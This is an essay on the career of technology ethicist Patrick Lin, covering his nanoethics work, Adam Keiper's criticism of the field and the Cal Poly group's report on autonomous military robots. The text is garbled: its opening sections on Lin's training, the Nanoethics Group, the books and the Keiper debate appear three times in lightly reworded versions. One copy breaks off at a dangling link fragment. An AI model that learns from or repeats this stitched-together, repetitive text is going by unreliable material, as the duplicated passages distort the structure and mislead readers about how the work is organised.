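# Patrick Lin: career and work of the Cal Poly technology ethicist

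## Philosophy training and first work on nanotechnology, up to 2007

Patrick Lin is a professor of philosophy at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) in San Luis Obispo, where he directs the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, which studies the risks and the ethical and social effects of new technologies. He first worked on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at scales of about 1 to 100 billionths of a metre. He then moved to human enhancement (the use of drugs, devices or biological changes to raise abilities above normal), then to military robots, and later to driverless cars, cyberwarfare, outer space and artificial intelligence. According to NASA's *Patrick Lin, Ph.D*, he has briefed or worked with the United Nations, the CIA, the US Department of Defense, Google and Tesla, among many others.

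His field, technology ethics, is the branch of applied ethics that asks how people should design, use and govern technologies. Cal Poly's *Early Detection Systems for Technology Ethics* describes scientists asking "Can we?" while the group asks "Should we?" That slogan is fair, but it makes the work sound like a yes-or-no decision. Lin gave a more useful description in a 2005 interview with the editor Rocky Rawstern in *Preparing for Nanotech*. He said that experts can list a product's likely benefits and harms, but the list won't show whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Somebody has to weigh them and give reasons for the judgment. A harm isn't enough to decide against a product, since every initiative has drawbacks.

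Lin took his BA in philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley, and his PhD at UC Santa Barbara, and has a background in the biosciences, according to *Patrick Lin*, a profile from CETEP, an ethics project in Prague. Cal Poly's *Patrick Lin* also lists an MA from Santa Barbara. By 2005 he had taught university courses in ethics, critical thinking and political theory, and had worked as a technology and business media consultant for clients including Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard and JetBlue. Some of that media experience seems to have carried over to the organisation he later founded, which issued press releases for its launch, its conference talks and its book. Jo Ann Lloyd's *Patrick Lin*, a profile for Cal Poly Magazine, dates his professional involvement in the field to 2002. Lin told her that he was a curious child who liked science and engineering but also cared about their effects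 on society and the environment.

### The Nanoethics Group

In 2003 Lin and Fritz Allhoff, another philosopher from Santa Barbara, founded the Nanoethics Group to study the ethical and social questions that nanotechnology raises. Allhoff finished his doctorate, which UCSB lists under the title *Evolution and Ethics*, two years later. The Nanoethics Group (2005) first announced itself to the public on 3 October 2005 as a non-partisan think tank, with Lin as research director. Allhoff was by then teaching at Western Michigan University. The group was already working with James Moor, who chaired the philosophy department at Dartmouth College, and John Weckert, a specialist in information technology at Charles Sturt University in Australia.

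The group was a nonprofit funded by its participants, the trade paper Computerwoche reported in *Group asks to evaluate nanotech ethics, safety risks*. Its advisory board of about 30 researchers included Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil; a Mayo Clinic physician; and an engineer from General Dynamics. The group itself was small, and a critic who looked at it in 2007 counted three men.

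Outside funding came through the universities. At the launch, the group said that Lin would become a post-doctoral associate at Dartmouth under a grant application then pending at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research. The NSF awarded Dartmouth $114,931 for work on nanotechnology and human enhancement from September 2006 to August 2009, and by August 2007 Lin was listing both Dartmouth and Cal Poly as his affiliations. A parallel award to Western Michigan brought the total to about $250,000, according to *U.S. nanotechnology funds study ethics of human enhancement*, a post by Christine for the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology.

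The grant project covered concrete questions, such as whether there is a right to enhancement, whether an army may enhance soldiers for particular tasks, and whether it matters if a device sits inside the body or on it. The team promised guidelines on which enhancements are acceptable and in what circumstances, and later delivered a report, Allhoff, Lin and colleagues' *Ethics of Human Enhancement* (2009). Christine liked the questions but worried that other countries might be building the technology while Americans and Europeans debated it, and that whoever builds a technology first has a large say in how people use it. None of the project questions she listed addresses this concern.

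### The argument for starting early

Lin argued for discussing ethics before products arrive because moral attitudes change more slowly than technology. He told Rawstern that these attitudes change slowly, with occasional bursts of revolution, and that respect for people of every colour, sex and religion took a century of struggle that is not over. If debating a new device takes longer than building it, a debate that begins when the device goes on sale begins too late. Lin therefore wanted to discuss even remote uses straight away. He told New Times, a San Luis Obispo weekly, that autonomous killing robots might be five, ten or twenty years off, but "it's not too early to talk about ethics now."

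Lin returned most often to nanotechnology's uses in surveillance, enhancement and war. Listening devices might become too small to see, or small enough to implant in people without their knowledge. Artificial red blood cells might keep a patient supplied with oxygen during a heart attack, and the same cells would boost an athlete's performance. I think the blood cell example is the better one because the technology is the same in both cases and only the purpose differs.

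## Philosophy training and first work on nanotechnology, up to 2007

Patrick Lin is a professor of philosophy at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) in San Luis Obispo. He directs its Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, which studies the risks and the ethical and social effects of new technologies. He began with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). He then moved to human enhancement (the use of drugs, devices or biological changes to raise abilities above normal), then to military robots, and later to driverless cars, outer space and artificial intelligence. According to NASA's *Patrick Lin, Ph.D*, he has briefed or worked with the United Nations, the CIA, the US Department of Defense, Google and Tesla, among many others.

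His field, technology ethics, is the branch of applied ethics that studies how people should design, use and govern technologies. Cal Poly's *Early Detection Systems for Technology Ethics* describes the group asking "Should we?" while scientists ask "Can we?" The slogan is fair, but it makes the work sound like a yes-or-no decision. Lin described the work more fully in a 2005 interview with the editor Rocky Rawstern, in *Preparing for Nanotech*. He said that experts can list a technology's likely benefits and harms, but somebody still has to work out whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and give reasons. Finding a harm doesn't settle the matter, since every initiative has drawbacks.

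Lin earned a BA in philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley, and a PhD at UC Santa Barbara, and has a background in the biosciences, according to CETEP's *Patrick Lin*, a profile from an EU-funded project in Prague. Cal Poly's *Patrick Lin* also lists an MA from Santa Barbara. By 2005 he had taught university courses in ethics, critical thinking and political theory, and had worked as a technology and business media consultant for clients including Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard and JetBlue. His consulting seems to have had some influence on the organisation he co-founded, which issued press releases for its launch, its conference talks and its book.

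In *Patrick Lin*, a profile for Cal Poly Magazine, Jo Ann Lloyd dates Lin's professional involvement in the field to 2002, though his interest was older. He told her he was a curious child who liked science and engineering but also cared about their effect on society and the environment.

### The Nanoethics Group

Lin and Fritz Allhoff founded the Nanoethics Group in 2003 to study the ethical and social questions that nanotechnology raises. Allhoff was then two years from finishing a doctorate at Santa Barbara on evolution and ethics. The group did not present itself to the public until 3 October 2005, when it described itself as a non-partisan think tank (The Nanoethics Group, 2005). Lin was its research director, and Allhoff was by then teaching at Western Michigan University. The group was already working with James Moor, who chaired the philosophy department at Dartmouth College, and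 John Weckert of Charles Sturt University in Australia.

The group was a nonprofit funded by its participants, according to Computerwoche's *Group asks to evaluate nanotech ethics, safety risks*. Its advisory board of about 30 researchers included Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil; a Mayo Clinic physician; and an engineer from General Dynamics. The group itself was small, and a critic who looked at it in 2007 counted three men.

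According to the launch announcement, Lin was to become a post-doctoral associate at Dartmouth under a grant application to the National Science Foundation, a US government funder of research. The foundation later awarded Dartmouth $114,931 for work on nanotechnology and human enhancement from September 2006 to August 2009. By August 2007, Lin was listing both Dartmouth and Cal Poly as affiliations. In *U.S. nanotechnology funds study ethics of human enhancement*, written for the Foresight Institute, an organisation devoted to nanotechnology, Christine reported that the group's principals received about $250,000 in all through Dartmouth and Western Michigan.

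The grant questions included whether there is a right to enhancement, whether an army may enhance soldiers for particular tasks, and whether it matters if a device is inside the body or on it. The team promised guidelines on which enhancements are acceptable and in what circumstances, and the work led to a report, *Ethics of Human Enhancement* by Allhoff, Lin and colleagues (2009). Christine liked the questions but was uneasy about the exercise. She worried that other countries might be building the technology while Americans and Europeans debated it, and that whoever builds a technology first can have a huge influence on its use, however the debates turn out. None of the project questions she listed addresses this concern.

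### The argument for starting early

Lin argued for doing the ethics before products arrive because moral attitudes can change more slowly than technology. He told Rawstern that they evolve slowly, with occasional spikes of revolution, and that respect for people of every colour, sex and religion took much of a century's struggle to establish, a struggle that isn't over. If a new device takes longer to debate than to build, a debate that starts when it goes on sale starts too late. Lin therefore wanted to discuss even remote uses straight away. He told New Times, a San Luis Obispo paper, that autonomous killing robots might be five, ten or twenty years off, but "it's not too early to talk about ethics now."

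Surveillance, enhancement and war were recurring topics. Listening devices might become too small to see, or small enough to implant in people without their knowledge. Artificial red blood cells might keep oxygen flowing during a heart attack, and the same cells would boost an athlete's performance. Only the purpose differs between these two uses, so a rule about the technology alone can't separate them. In *Nanoethics and Human Enhancement*, Lin and Allhoff likewise distinguished enhancing bodies and minds from treating them. The launch announcement also raised the prospect of terrorists taking a person apart molecule by molecule.

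Lin cited Viagra as an example of a product with a foreseeable side effect that nobody foresaw. He had watched a television report about a retirement home where sexually transmitted disease had risen sharply. The residents were taking the drug, and they belonged to a generation that had typically learned little about safe sex. He thought a few smart people in a room with the manufacturer could have predicted this.

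They probably could have, but they would have been working with a finished drug, a known effect and a known group of customers. The example makes a good case for thinking about side effects during a product's testing or just before its release. It is much weaker support for discussing machines that nobody has built, and it is an anecdote from the news, told with hindsight.

A second precedent was genetically modified food. In *Nanotechnology's Dilemmas*, Lin blamed the biotechnology industry's neglect of health and environmental worries for a public backlash that severely hindered progress and drove down share prices. This appeal to the industry's self-interest fit the middle position he wanted the group to hold, between executives who dismissed ethics and alarmists who predicted doom. Products containing nanoparticles, such as sunscreens and cosmetics, were already on sale, and Lin was fairly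 firm that companies should pause for safety studies before rushing more of them to market.

He was more cautious about law. The Nanoethics Group (2006) summarised his view ahead of a talk at an industry congress in November 2006. The argument for stricter regulation seemed defensible against five main objections, including that industry could regulate itself, but political resistance might force an interim compromise, perhaps until someone could point to an actual victim of nanoparticles. That may well have been right as a forecast about American politics, but it has rules following harm, which the Viagra story was supposed to warn against.

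### The books

The group's main product in these years was an anthology, *Nanoethics: The Ethical and Social Implications of Nanotechnology*, which John Wiley & Sons published in August 2007. Allhoff, Lin, Moor and Weckert edited it. The Nanoethics Group (2007) announced that the book had 416 pages by nearly 40 experts and that the paperback was priced at $39.95 to encourage its use in university courses. Lin complained that earlier work mostly stuck to near-term matters of environment, health and safety. He told New Times that those were important, but that the editors also wanted to look further ahead, at privacy and enhancement and, later still, space travel.

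The essays range from near-term to far-term questions. Lin and Allhoff's opening chapter defines nanotechnology by the novel properties that materials show at the nanoscale, so small size alone doesn't qualify. In a chapter on military uses, Daniel Moore speculates that nanotechnology could end large-scale wars and leave advanced nations policing less developed ones. Bostrom and Kurzweil, both advisers to the group, also contributed. The editors reprinted "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 essay in which the technologist Bill Joy proposed a moratorium on some frontier research until people understood its consequences. Lin disagreed with that proposal.

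The same publisher then released a second book, *What Is Nanotechnology and Why Does It Matter? From Science to Ethics*, by Allhoff, Lin and Moore. Lin's biographies date it to 2010, while Philosophie.ch's *Patrick Lin* gives 2009.

### Keiper's criticism and Lin's reply

By the spring of 2007, nanoethics had federally funded centres, a new journal and many conferences. Adam Keiper, an editor at the journal The New Atlantis, thought this had all come too soon. His article there, *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, compared the field with bioethics, which took up problems that medicine had posed for a very long time, whereas nanoethicists had no such backlog. Existing nanotechnology was mostly materials science, and it raised a fairly narrow set of familiar questions about toxicity and regulation. People were excited by the machines Eric Drexler had described in the 1980s, which would build objects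 by placing atoms one at a time, but no such machine existed, and it was uncertain whether one was possible.

Keiper argued that much of the literature moved from the materials to the machines without addressing the doubts in between. Something imaginable may be impossible. If it is possible, it may never happen, and if it does happen, it may not go as expected and will surely have unintended consequences. Keiper called this the problem of facts. He also saw a problem of politics, such as who would negotiate arms control for weapons that don't exist, and a problem of values. He thought nanoethicists took their values ready-made from opinion surveys or fashion and avoided asking what human goods they wanted to defend. He considered an ethics that aims only to "keep up" with technology shallow.

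Lin replied in a letter in the Summer 2007 issue of The New Atlantis. He agreed that ethics must rest on real science and that some predictions will look plainly wrong in hindsight, but he denied that uncertainty is a reason to wait. He compared the problem to counterterrorism, where planners don't know how terrorists will next attack but still think through many scenarios, accepting that most won't happen. He argued that it is better to be early than late, since there is almost no chance of being exactly on time.

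The terrorism comparison is weaker than it looks. People who plan for attacks can study earlier ones, and they know that bombs exist. In 2007, an ethicist thinking about nanomachines had none to study, and scientists had not agreed that one was possible. Lin had come close to admitting this two years before, when he told Rawstern that if Kurzweil was right about the pace of progress, nobody could predict life in 2020. Keiper pointed out in his rejoinder that premature ethics can lead to bad policy, which encourages harmful uses or holds back good ones. Lin's letter does not account for that harm, although his own warning against "knee-jerk" regulation suggests he was aware of it.

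Lin's argument about method was stronger. Joy's moratorium would put all the ethics first, and Lin objected that nobody can weigh harms and benefits without facts that only development supplies. But leaving the ethics until last lets avoidable harm happen, so he argued that ethicists should work continually as the technology develops and revise their judgments as the facts come in. He traced this idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that understanding of machines should advance in step with their performance. Keiper accused Lin of reversing himself, since he now admitted that the full facts were a long way off. That seems unfair, because partial facts can support provisional judgments. Keiper ended by asking ethicists to apply longstanding principles to nanotechnology "as it develops", which seems to differ little from Lin's proposal, except over how much time to spend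 on imagined cases in the meantime.

Lin's reply doesn't really answer the criticism that nanotechnology's ethical issues didn't need a discipline of their own. He wrote that nanotechnology was costing money, making money and enabling new products, which shows that there is an industry but not that its moral problems differ from those of other industries. Keiper could easily ask whether the world would be better if universities had housed automobile ethicists in 1900, with their own journal.

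He had company, some of it close to Lin. *["Nanoethic"?](#)*

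## Philosophy training and first work on nanotechnology, up to 2007

Patrick Lin is a professor of philosophy at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) in San Luis Obispo and director of its Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, which studies the risks and the ethical and social effects of new technologies. He began with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). He then moved to human enhancement (the use of drugs, devices or biological changes to raise abilities above normal), then to military robots, and later to driverless cars, outer space and artificial intelligence. According to NASA's *Patrick Lin, Ph.D*, he has briefed or worked with the United Nations, the CIA, the US Department of Defense, Google and Tesla, among many others.

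Lin's field, technology ethics, is the branch of applied ethics concerned with how people should design, use and govern technologies. Cal Poly's *Early Detection Systems for Technology Ethics* describes the group as asking "Should we?" while scientists ask "Can we?" Lin gave a fuller description in *Preparing for Nanotech*, a 2005 interview with the editor Rocky Rawstern. Experts can list a technology's likely benefits and harms, he said, but somebody still has to work out whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and give reasons. A harm on the list isn't enough to decide against a technology, since every initiative has drawbacks.

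Lin has a BA in philosophy from the University of California, Berkeley, a PhD from UC Santa Barbara, and a background in the biosciences, according to CETEP's *Patrick Lin*, a profile from an EU-funded project in Prague. Cal Poly's *Patrick Lin* also lists an MA from Santa Barbara. By 2005 he had taught university courses in ethics, critical thinking and political theory, and had worked as a technology and business media consultant for clients including Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard and JetBlue. The consulting seems to have somewhat influenced the organisation he co-founded, which issued press releases for its launch, its conference talks and its book.

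*Patrick Lin*, Jo Ann Lloyd's profile for Cal Poly Magazine, dates his professional involvement in the field to 2002. Lin told her that even as a curious child who liked science and engineering, he cared about their effect on society and the environment.

### The Nanoethics Group

Lin and Fritz Allhoff founded the Nanoethics Group in 2003 to study the ethical and social questions that nanotechnology raises. Allhoff was then two years from finishing a doctorate at Santa Barbara on evolution and ethics. The group first presented itself to the public on 3 October 2005, as a non-partisan think tank with Lin as research director (The Nanoethics Group, 2005). By then Allhoff was teaching at Western Michigan University, and the group was already working with James Moor, who chaired the philosophy department at Dartmouth College, and John Weckert of Charles Sturt University in Australia.

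The group was a nonprofit funded by its participants, according to Computerwoche's *Group asks to evaluate nanotech ethics, safety risks*. Its advisory board of about 30 researchers included Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil; a Mayo Clinic physician; and an engineer from General Dynamics. The group itself was small, and a critic who looked at it in 2007 counted three men.

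According to the launch announcement, Lin was to become a post-doctoral associate at Dartmouth under a grant application to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government funder of research. The NSF later awarded Dartmouth $114,931 for work on nanotechnology and human enhancement from September 2006 to August 2009. By August 2007, Lin was listing both Dartmouth and Cal Poly as affiliations. The group's principals received about $250,000 in all through Dartmouth and Western Michigan, according to Christine's *U.S. nanotechnology funds study ethics of human enhancement*, a report for the Foresight Institute, an organisation devoted to nanotechnology.

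The team's grant questions included whether there is a right to enhancement, whether an army may enhance soldiers for particular tasks, and whether it matters if a device sits inside the body or on it. The team promised guidelines on which enhancements are acceptable and in what circumstances, and the work led to a report, *Ethics of Human Enhancement* by Allhoff, Lin and colleagues (2009). Christine liked the questions but was uneasy about the exercise, because other countries might be building the technology while Americans and Europeans debated it. Whoever builds a technology first can have a huge influence on its use, however the debates turn out, and none of the questions she listed from the project addresses this.

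### The argument for starting early

Lin argued that ethical debate should start before a product goes on sale, because the debate may take longer than building the product. He told Rawstern that moral attitudes evolve slowly, with occasional revolutions; respect for people of every colour, sex and religion took much of a century's struggle to establish, and the struggle isn't over. Lin wanted to discuss even remote uses straight away. He told New Times, a San Luis Obispo paper, that autonomous killing robots might be five, ten or twenty years off, but "it's not too early to talk about ethics now."

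Surveillance, enhancement and war were recurring topics. Listening devices might become too small to see, or small enough to implant in people without their knowledge. Artificial red blood cells might keep oxygen flowing during a heart attack, but they would also boost an athlete's performance. Because the technology is the same in both cases and only the purpose differs, a rule about the technology alone can't separate them. *Nanoethics and Human Enhancement*, by Lin and Allhoff, made the same distinction between treating bodies and minds and enhancing them. The launch announcement also raised the prospect of terrorists taking a person apart at the molecular level.

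Lin used Viagra as an example of a product with a side effect that somebody should have foreseen. He recalled a television report about a retirement home with a sharp rise in sexually transmitted disease. The residents were taking the drug, and they belonged to a generation that had typically learned little about safe sex. He thought a few smart people in a room with the manufacturer could have predicted this.

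They probably could have, but they would have been working with a finished drug that had a known effect and a known group of customers. The example is a good argument for thinking about side effects while a product is being tested or just before its release. It is a much weaker argument for discussing machines that nobody has built, and it is a news anecdote told with hindsight.

In *Nanotechnology's Dilemmas*, Lin used genetically modified food as a larger precedent, blaming the biotechnology industry's neglect of health and environmental worries for a public backlash that crippled progress and sank share prices. This argument appeals to companies' self-interest, and it fits the middle position he wanted the group to hold, between executives who brushed ethics aside and alarmists who predicted doom. He was fairly firm that companies should pause for safety studies before rushing to market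 more products like the sunscreens and cosmetics containing nanoparticles that were already on sale.

He was more cautious about law. Ahead of a talk at an industry congress in November 2006, The Nanoethics Group (2006) summarised his view that the argument for stricter regulation seemed defensible against five main objections, including one about self-regulation. However, political resistance might require some interim compromise, perhaps until someone could point to an actual victim of nanoparticles. That may well have been right as a forecast about American politics, but the Viagra story was supposed to warn against waiting for harm before making rules.

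### The books

The group's main product in these years was *Nanoethics: The Ethical and Social Implications of Nanotechnology*, an anthology edited by Allhoff, Lin, Moor and Weckert, which John Wiley & Sons published in August 2007. The Nanoethics Group (2007) announced a 416-page book with papers from nearly 40 experts and a paperback price of $39.95, meant to get it into university courses. Lin complained that earlier work mostly stuck to near-term environmental, health and safety issues. He told New Times that those were important, but that the editors also wanted to consider longer-term issues such as privacy and enhancement and, further out, space travel.

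Lin and Allhoff's opening chapter defines nanotechnology by the novel properties that materials show at the nanoscale, not by small size alone. In a chapter on military uses, Daniel Moore speculates that nanotechnology could end large-scale wars and leave advanced nations policing less developed ones. Bostrom and Kurzweil, both advisers to the group, also contributed. The editors reprinted the technologist Bill Joy's 2000 essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", though Lin did not agree with Joy's proposal for a moratorium on some frontier science until people understood its consequences.

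Allhoff, Lin and Moore then published *What Is Nanotechnology and Why Does It Matter? From Science to Ethics* with Wiley-Blackwell. Lin's NASA biography dates the book to 2010, while Philosophie.ch's *Patrick Lin* gives 2009. As the subtitle indicates, it covers the science first and then the ethics.

### Keiper's criticism and Lin's reply

By the spring of 2007, nanoethics had federally funded centres, a new journal and many conferences. Adam Keiper, an editor at *The New Atlantis*, thought this was premature. His article there, *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, compared the field with bioethics, which took up problems that had existed in medicine for a very long time. Nanoethics had no such long-standing problems to address. Existing nanotechnology was mostly materials science, which raised a fairly narrow set of familiar concerns, chiefly toxicity and regulation. People were excited by Eric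 Drexler's vision from the 1980s of machines that build objects by placing atoms precisely, but such machines might never exist.

Keiper argued that much of the literature moved from the materials to the machines without addressing the doubts in between. Something imaginable may be impossible. If it is possible, it may never happen, and if it does happen, it may not go as expected and will surely have unintended consequences. Keiper called this the problem of facts, and added a problem of politics (how would arms control come about for weapons that don't exist?) and a problem of values. He thought nanoethicists took their values ready-made from surveys or fashion and avoided asking what human goods they wanted to defend. An ethics that aims only to "keep up" with technology struck him as shallow.

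Lin's answer appeared among the letters in the Summer 2007 issue of The New Atlantis. He agreed that ethics must draw on real science and that some predictions will look plainly wrong in hindsight, but he rejected the idea that uncertainty is a reason to wait. He compared the problem to counterterrorism, where planners don't know exactly how the next attack will happen but still think through many scenarios and would rather be over-prepared. He argued that being early is better than being late, and that the odds of being exactly on time are close to nil.

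The terrorism comparison is weaker than it looks. People who plan for attacks can study earlier ones, and they know that bombs exist. An ethicist thinking about nanomachines in 2007 had no machine to study, and scientists did not agree that one was possible. Lin had come close to admitting this two years before, when he told Rawstern that if Kurzweil was right about the pace of progress, nobody could predict life in 2020. Keiper also pointed out in his rejoinder that premature ethics can lead to bad policy, which encourages harmful uses or holds back good ones. Lin does not account for that harm in his letter, although his own warning against "knee-jerk" regulation suggests he knew of it.

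Lin's argument about method was stronger. Joy's moratorium would put all the ethics first, and Lin objected that nobody can weigh harms and benefits without facts, which scientists could not yet supply. But leaving the ethics until last lets avoidable harm happen. He therefore proposed that ethicists work continually as the technology develops and revise their judgments as the facts come in. He traced this idea to Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that understanding of machines should advance in step with their performance. Keiper accused Lin of reversing himself, since he now admitted that the full facts were a long way off. That seems unfair, because partial facts can support provisional judgments. Keiper himself ended by asking ethicists to apply longstanding principles to nanotechnology "as it develops", which seems to differ from Lin's proposal mainly in how much time to spend on imagined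 cases in the meantime.

Lin's reply doesn't really answer the criticism that none of this needed a discipline of its own. He wrote that nanotechnology was costing money, making money and enabling new products, which shows that there is an industry but not that its moral problems differ from anyone else's. Keiper could easily ask whether the world would be better if universities had housed automobile ethicists in 1900, perhaps with their own journal.

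Others held views similar to Keiper's, including some people close to Lin. *“Nanoethic”?* (2007), a paper in the Hastings Center Report, argues that a special ethical framework for nanotechnology is impossible and unnecessary, because medicine, genetics and other technologies already raise the same issues. Weckert, Lin's co-editor, wrote in the first issue of the journal *NanoEthics* that it was unclear whether the issues would be new in any interesting sense. In the same journal that November, Allhoff (2007) noted the field's "substantial research funding" and the rapid growth in its publication outlets, then argued that none of its issues is unique to nanotechnology.

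Lin agreed that at least some nanoethicists avoid the deep questions about values, and replied that ethics in general has this problem. The abortion debate persists because people disagree about basic values, and nobody can wait for agreement on those before starting work. He is right about that, but his alternative, that ethicists should start from their own perspectives, doesn't help a reader choose between those perspectives.

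The best answer to the charge that nanoethics was premature came from other correspondents, the historians Cyrus Mody, Patrick McCray and Jody Roberts. They observed that the microchip industry was more than half a century old, now worked at the nanoscale, and had left 29 toxic sites on the federal clean-up list in one California county, yet no cohort of professional ethicists had taken an interest. Keiper replied that policymakers had dealt with pollution for years without one. Still, the industry was an existing case with actual victims, and Lin, who preferred to discuss future developments, had made little use of it.

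Lin signed his letter as a visiting assistant professor at Cal Poly. The present group formed there in 2007 and soon went beyond nanotechnology. According to the university, work on human enhancement led to work on robots and AI, and many of the same questions came up each time. So the questions were probably never very specific to nanotechnology, as Keiper suspected. If so, Lin's work on them was not wasted, whatever becomes of Drexler's machines.

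## The Cal Poly group and the work on robots with Abney and Bekey, 2007 to 2013

In Cal Poly's *Class Acts*, a faculty profile from his tenth year there, Lin recalled that the university had decided to build up technology ethics just as he was looking to move to San Luis Obispo for family reasons. He put the job down to being in the right place at the right time. He later told Cal Poly that philosophers and engineers at typical universities tend to keep to their own subjects, and asked who could understand the need for technology ethics better than a polytechnic. This case for a polytechnic may be hindsight, but it fits his first big project at Cal Poly, which paired two philosophers with a roboticist.

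In October 2007 The Nanoethics Group still listed Lin as a visiting assistant professor. He was an associate professor by the 2013–14 academic year, when Lloyd profiled him. He was also an ethics fellow at the US Naval Academy, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and NASA lists him at the academy's Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership. He seems to have kept his Cal Poly post during that time, because *Robots in War* (2009), a book chapter by Lin, Bekey and Abney, lists him at both institutions.

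### The group and its names

Cal Poly dates the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group to 2007, which is probably when Lin's older organisation, the Nanoethics Group, joined the university. In October 2007 he was still sending out press releases from San Luis Obispo as the Nanoethics Group's director. By February 2009 it had become the Ethics + Emerging Technologies Group, according to *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2009), a post on the Moral Machines blog.

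The change from "Technologies" to "Sciences" is harder to date. Two versions of the group's report for the US Navy are both dated 20 December 2008, but the earlier version has the interim name on its cover and the later one has the present name. The press release for the report, dated 2 February 2009, also has the present name, although the blog post from the day before used the interim one. Somebody probably updated the cover and the release later without changing the dates.

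Accounts also differ on who founded the group. In Mustang News, Shaun Kahmann names Lin and Keith Abney, a philosophy lecturer at Cal Poly, as the co-founders. The third member of the robot project was an engineer, George Bekey. According to the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009), he was an emeritus professor at the University of Southern California, where he had founded the robotics laboratory, and had written *Autonomous Robots* (2005).

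### The report for the Navy

According to Kahmann, the Office of Naval Research paid the group about $90,000 between 2007 and 2009. The group produced a report of about a hundred pages, *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008). Lin, Bekey and Abney wanted to guide research on armed robots and made clear that they did not want to delay it. They were surprised that a Defense Department plan for unmanned systems up to 2032 never used the word "ethics". They also repeated Lin's earlier warning about a public backlash.

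Much of the thinking came from outside Cal Poly. The chapter on programming morality draws on a book by Wendell Wallach of Yale and Colin Allen of Indiana University, and the chapter on law credits Peter Asaro of Rutgers. All three were paid consultants. The authors also thanked Robert Sparrow and Noel Sharkey, two critics whose objections they try to answer.

They define a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. A remote-controlled toy car doesn't qualify because it depends entirely on its operator, but a Predator drone counts to the extent that it makes some decisions of its own, such as how to navigate. They define autonomy as the capacity to operate in the real world without external control for extended periods once switched on, deliberately leaving out free will and moral responsibility. Autonomous weapons already existed by this standard, since the Navy's Phalanx system,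 a last defence against incoming missiles, seemed to make attack decisions without human approval.

Following the Georgia Tech roboticist Ron Arkin, the group aimed for a robot that would behave better in battle than people do. They set aside whether anyone could build a perfectly ethical one. A US Army survey of troops in Iraq suggested that human conduct set a low standard. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines thought that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade, and about one in ten reported mistreating a civilian unnecessarily. A robot would not act out of fear, anger or a desire to avenge dead friends. It could also record what the soldiers around it did, which might deter atrocities, though the group acknowledged that this might also damage trust within a squad.

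Lin and his colleagues rely throughout on comparing robots with human soldiers. When critics object that no machine can tell a fighter from a bystander, Lin and his colleagues answer that soldiers often get this wrong too. They imagine a girl chasing a ball towards a robot in a building known to harbour terrorists, and suggest that the robot may be less likely to shoot her than a soldier full of adrenaline. That may be true, but a child can be shot because her actions are misread as well as out of panic. Sharkey gave the example of a child who points her ice cream cone at a patrol robot.

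### Programming morality

The designers of a robot with one narrow job may be able to foresee every choice it will face and program the right responses. A robot that meets situations nobody planned for needs some ability to assess moral considerations itself. The authors call this ability functional morality and examine two ways of providing it.

A top-down approach starts with a moral theory and turns it into rules that software can follow. The most familiar example is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which begin by forbidding a robot to harm a human. A criminal could get around them by dividing a murder among several robots, so that one places the dynamite, another attaches the cord and a third lights it, and none has the information to recognise the harm. The laws also don't suit armies, which want robots that harm some humans. Telling the robot to calculate the best outcome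 doesn't work either, because it can't trace the effects of every option in the time it has, and the calculation might favour killing an innocent person.

In a bottom-up approach, the robot learns by trial, error and feedback, roughly as a child does. Alan Turing proposed something similar for artificial intelligence in 1950. Learning handles variety better, but it works best with one clear goal, and on a battlefield there are several goals and the information is poor. It also gives the robot no guidance in a situation unlike any it has met.

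Lin and colleagues prefer a hybrid of fixed rules and learning, modelled on virtue ethics, the theory that morality is about character more than single acts. Virtues depend partly on a person's role, so a soldier's differ from an auditor's. Engineers could therefore aim for a "virtuous partial character" instead of a complete conscience, and the military could keep the robot out of situations it can't handle. That restriction is probably the most practical idea in the chapter, although it leaves much of the moral judgment to whoever decides where the robot goes.

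None of this was ready in 2008, so Lin, Abney and Bekey proposed a stopgap. Engineers would program the robot to obey the laws of war, which are the international rules for conducting armed conflict, and the rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may fire during a particular mission. The three first write as if these rules make clear what is legal, but several chapters later they concede that the rules are vague and may conflict. For example, a soldier has to use judgment to decide whether to kill one high-ranking enemy if five civilians will die as well, but a program may need a specific limit on civilian deaths, and nobody has settled on one. The later chapter seems right, and if it is, the stopgap requires much of the judgment that engineers didn't yet know how to program.

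More boldly, they argue that once robots can identify targets at least as well as remote human operators, the laws of war would permit or even require their use, and armies could drop the requirement for human "eyes on target". The philosopher Michael Walzer holds that soldiers must take precautions to protect civilians even when this increases the danger to themselves. People are understandably reluctant to do so, but a robot need not have any instinct for self-preservation.

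### Who answers for a robot's crimes

Existing law deals with many of the harms a robot might cause. If a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger or to take reasonable care, an injured person can sue, as with any other product. A court can also divide responsibility, for example by assigning 10 per cent to one party and 90 per cent to another. This is useful when a robot's camera, battery and recognition software may all have contributed to an accident. Later, the law might treat more advanced robots somewhat as it treats children, as quasi-persons with limited rights and duties.

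It is harder to see how a robot could be punished. A corporation has no body, but courts can fine it because it exists to make money. A robot has a body, but Lin, Abney and Bekey doubt that physically punishing it would achieve anything. Destroying a dangerous robot would be a precaution against further harm, like destroying a dangerous animal.

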